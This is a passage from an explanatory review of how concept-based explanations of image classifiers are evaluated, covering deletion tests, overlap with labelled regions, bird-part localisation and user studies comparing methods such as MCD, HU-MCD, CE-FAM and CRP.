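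Precise edges can also reveal information. If someone cuts a dog neatly out of a photograph, the hole still has the shape of a dog. A large background segment could reveal the outline of the object in front of it in the same way, so when Grobrügge and colleagues compute a segment's features, they slightly shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image.

### Which map does deletion test?

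Both versions test the two maps together, so a slow fall in accuracy could mean that the regions miss the concepts or that the order is wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the regions fixed and delete them once in order of activation and once in order of relevance. If accuracy fell faster with the relevance order, the relevance map would contain information that the activation map lacks. Neither the MCD nor the HU-MCD experiments include this comparison.

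The two orders can differ, as in the earlier example with four grid positions. Positions A and B go to concept 1, C goes to concept 2, and D goes to the complement and stays. For class 1, the total relevance is 3 in concept 1's region and 4 in concept 2's, so concept 2 goes first. The total activations are 6 and 4, so an order based on activation would start with concept 1.

Setting the feature vector at C to zero lowers the logit (excluding the bias) from 1.25 to 0.25. Setting those at A and B to zero lowers it only to 0.5. Deleting in relevance order therefore lowers the logit more, even though it removes one position instead of two. With averages instead of totals, both orders would start with concept 2, and this image could not be used to distinguish them. A comparison on real photographs would depend on those in which the two orders differ.

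Chormai and colleagues used a similar design to compare concept searches with and without relevance, but they changed the concepts as well as the order of removal.

Deletion has two further limits as a test of relevance. First, the order of removal depends only on the strongest concept in each region, but removing a region also removes weaker concepts that affected the score. Second, deletion barely tests negative relevance, because concepts with negative values are removed last, if at all. In the police van photograph, the only negative contribution came from the complement, which the test never removes.

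A more direct test of a negative value is to mask the region and see whether the class score rises. *CE-FAM* gives an example in which a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow regions corrected the classification. This is only one photograph, and CE-FAM measures a concept's contribution differently from MCD, by replacing the channels most important to the concept with an average value and recording how far the class score falls. The masking test would still work for any signed map.

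### Comparing maps with labelled regions

Several image collections label where things are, so another test is whether a concept's map highlights the right place. This is a fair test of an activation map if the concept is meant to represent the labelled thing. For example, a "wheel" map that is bright on the road and dark on the wheels is wrong.

The same test can mislead when applied to a relevance map, because a label records where a wheel is, not whether the network used it. In the watermark case, a correct relevance map had to highlight the lettering on the photograph. A map that highlighted only the safe would have overlapped better with the label "safe" but misrepresented the network. Likewise, the filter that responded to buttons without affecting "remote control" should have a blank relevance map for that class, even though the buttons are visible.

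High overlap with a label is also weak evidence that a concept is relevant to a class. The overlap is computed after the map is rescaled, so, like a correlation, it does not depend on how large the map's values originally were. It can therefore be high even when the class hardly depends on the concept.

*CE-FAM* acknowledges the underlying problem. It compares concept regions with labels but judges contributions by inspecting examples, because no ground truth for contributions exists.

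### Finding parts of a bird

Aysel and colleagues tested activation maps on photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts, such as "grey leg" or "hooked seabird beak". They used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which keeps a trained network's features but replaces its final layer. The model scores each concept by taking the dot product of the concept's vector and the pooled features, and a new linear layer predicts the species from these scores.

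They first checked whether the model's top-ranked concepts were present in the photograph. They ranked the concepts in three separate ways, by score, by weight for the predicted species, and by the product of the two. The score corresponds to activation, and the product to the relevance of a one-dimensional concept. The top concept was present in 84.3 per cent of test images when ranked by score, 49.3 per cent by product, and 39.2 per cent by weight alone. For correctly classified images, the figures were 85.4, 55.4 and 48.5 per cent.

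This is the closest these studies come to comparing activation and relevance directly, and activation agrees much better with the labels. Aysel and colleagues regard the product of a concept's score and its weight as the proper measure of importance, since the score alone does not determine the prediction. They conclude that the model's explanations are often unreliable, but this may be too harsh. If the score and weight are both negative, their product is positive, so a concept can support a species by being absent. For example, the top concept for one American redstart was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have used the lack of a white throat as evidence.

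The location metric tests the maps themselves. The photographs come with the central point of each of 12 body parts, and Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of these parts. They marked the brightest region of each concept's map and checked whether it contained the point for the matching body part. The fraction of the image that the region covers gives a rough chance level, because a randomly placed region would contain the point about that often.

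| Share of the image marked | Chance | Top concept by score | Top concept by score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 8.3% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| One quarter | 25% | 39.2% | 33.4% |
| One half | 50% | 54.5% | 59.0% |

Both ranking columns test activation maps, since the ranking only determines which concept's map to check. With half of the image marked, the maps located the right body part only slightly more often than chance. The modest gains over chance for smaller regions may not show that the maps can locate parts. Birds tend to be near the middle of a photograph, so a map that highlighted the whole bird would also beat chance. In one example, the map for "blue crown" was brightest around the leg.

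The concept vector may be at fault, rather than the formula for the map. A vector learned from pooled features may respond to a different body part that usually occurs with the concept, as in the earlier case of grey legs and grey bodies. MCD avoids this problem by grouping feature vectors from individual positions, but the study did not test MCD.

### Whole objects are easier than parts

*CE-FAM* reports better results for larger things. Its method trains a small additional network to predict whether a named concept is in the image by imitating CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It then combines many channels into one map for that concept. The researchers compared it with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which link a concept to single channels.

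The main measure compares the map with the labelled region at a range of brightness thresholds. At each threshold, it divides the overlap of the two areas by their union, and the area under the resulting curve gives a raw score. The raw score favours large objects, because even a random map overlaps well with something that fills the picture. The researchers therefore rescale it:

accuracy = (score − random score) / (ideal score − random score).

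A random map gets an accuracy of 0 and a perfect one gets 1. They also report a hit rate, the share of cases in which accuracy is above 0.5. The table shows their results for a ResNet50. Broden is the labelled collection from *Network Dissection*, and ImageNet-S outlines whole objects from ImageNet's own classes.

| Method | Accuracy, Broden | Hit rate, Broden | Accuracy, ImageNet-S | Hit rate, ImageNet-S |
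|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.239 | 14.9% | 0.614 | 74.4% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.220 | 10.5% | 0.588 | 66.2% |
| WWW | 0.180 | 4.8% | 0.595 | 67.4% |

The results differ much more between the two collections than between the methods. All three methods usually found a whole object that the network had learned to classify, but seldom found an arbitrary concept from Broden. The Broden figures use only the map that each method rated as most closely linked to the concept. When the researchers used the labels to pick the best of four candidate maps, CE-FAM's accuracy rose to 0.361 and its hit rate to 24.7 per cent. Many concepts therefore had a better map among the candidates, but a user without labels would not know which one to choose.

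Combining channels did not help with every type of concept. In the best-of-four comparison, CE-FAM's accuracy was 0.459 for objects, against 0.327 for CLIP-Dissect, but only 0.294 for colours, against 0.393. A single channel may well be enough for a colour. On a ResNet18, CE-FAM was also less accurate than both rival methods for whole objects, but had a much higher hit rate. The hit rate is the fairer comparison because the rival methods do not link every concept to a channel, and their accuracy figures leave out concepts without a linked channel.

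An accurate map can still score low on these tests, because the network may not represent the labelled concept at all, or may represent something narrower, such as the rim of a wheel. MCD finds concepts without names, so a researcher would first have to decide which label each concept should match, and a low overlap could mean that the researcher chose the wrong label.

### Are the brightest places the most reliable?

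Overlap tests score a map by how well it covers the whole object. Evidence from transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches called tokens, suggests that the brightest places in an activation map are more reliable than the rest. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured a concept's activation at each token as the dot product of the token's features and a concept vector.

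Most tokens inside a labelled region were hard to tell apart from tokens elsewhere. For one set of photographs, the test used a threshold that only 2 per cent of activations in images without the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40 per cent of the tokens that did show the concept were above this threshold. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, but only the "animal" map had extremely high values.

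Goldberg and colleagues then used the single strongest activation in an image to decide whether it contained the concept. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method finds every case without false alarms. With a Llama model that handles images and text, the strongest activation scored 0.83 on the COCO photographs, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model directly. On two other image collections, the strongest activation scored 0.82 compared with 0.71 for the best alternative, and 0.57 compared with 0.51.

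Taking the maximum could work well even if most of the labelled region were clearly active, so the researchers also varied the detection threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of activations from labelled regions passed. A lower threshold detected more of the concept but produced too many false positives. Maps based on the average features of the strongest tokens matched the labelled regions at least as well as maps based on the general concept vector, for all nine attribution methods in the main comparison.

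These results may not hold for convolutional networks such as ResNets, which lack attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention and prove that under certain conditions it widens the gaps between activations that are already high.

If the pattern did hold there, it would support MCD's use of each image's largest activation to choose prototypes. It would also be a reason not to judge whether a concept is present from MCD's normalised maps, because the study uses the same thresholds for all images, and normalised values are not comparable between images.

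### Can people recognise the concepts?

Grobrügge and colleagues tested whether people could match a highlighted region to the right concept. Each question showed a photograph with one region marked and five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. The 41 participants could choose up to three concepts or none. Each person answered five questions for each of HU-MCD, ACE and MCD, giving 205 answers per method. The participants also said which concepts they recognised and described them in one or two words.

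| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Recognisable concepts with a unique description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

A single random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time, so people did only a little better than chance with MCD. Yet they said they recognised half of its concepts, slightly more than ACE's. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar. A participant might recognise two concepts as car parts without being able to say which one the marked region belonged to. Participants' descriptions fit this explanation. For MCD, descriptions of different concepts were nearly as similar in meaning as different people's descriptions of the same concept (0.38 against 0.41), while for HU-MCD the gap was much larger (0.28 against 0.49).

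Part of MCD's difficulty may come from the set-up. The question format needed five concepts per class, so the researchers made MCD find at least that many, which may have split some concepts it would otherwise have kept together. HU-MCD's segments come from a model trained on outlines that people had drawn or approved, which probably helps explain why people found them easier to name.

The researchers examined the concepts and the activation maps. They kept the ten most influential concepts for each class, so relevance partly determined which concepts appeared, but activation determined the marked regions and the example images. Participants did not need to know whether a concept raised or lowered the class score.

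### Can people tell what influenced a prediction?

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether explanations help people judge what influenced a prediction. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image as a clue. Participants saw explanations of predictions for images with such a border and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction. Every image had the border, so participants could not answer correctly just by noticing it.

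The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2022 and assigned 25 to each of five methods. One group saw CRP's concept maps with example images chosen by relevance. The other four groups saw a single heatmap for the whole prediction, produced by LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or integrated gradients.

With CRP, people detected the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it had an effect and correctly rejected it in 72.6 per cent of the cases where it had none. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9 and 52.6 per cent, so its users were close to guessing when the border had no effect. With integrated gradients, people were close to guessing in both kinds of case (53.7 and 49.7 per cent). CRP's advantage over every other method was statistically significant, but its users still wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect.

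Participants' confidence and their ratings of clarity were poor indicators of how well they did. The integrated gradients group was the most confident, at about 77 per cent, just ahead of the CRP group at 76 per cent. Participants rated integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest explanations and CRP as the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP may have overwhelmed some people with information. A survey of user satisfaction alone would therefore have favoured a method that hardly helped.

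The participants also knew in advance which artefact to look for, so the study does not show how well CRP would help people find an unknown shortcut, which is harder. It also does not show which part of the explanation helped, because the CRP group had both separate concept maps and example images, while the other groups had neither.

Neither user study compared activation maps with relevance maps. In the border study, if both networks had a channel that detected borders, activation maps for a "black border" concept could have been equally bright for both, and people could not have used them to tell the networks apart. In the matching task, a relevance map could have been blank on a region that clearly showed the concept. A direct comparison would show two groups the same photographs, give one group activation maps and the other relevance maps for the same concepts, and ask both groups where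 each concept is and whether it affected the prediction.
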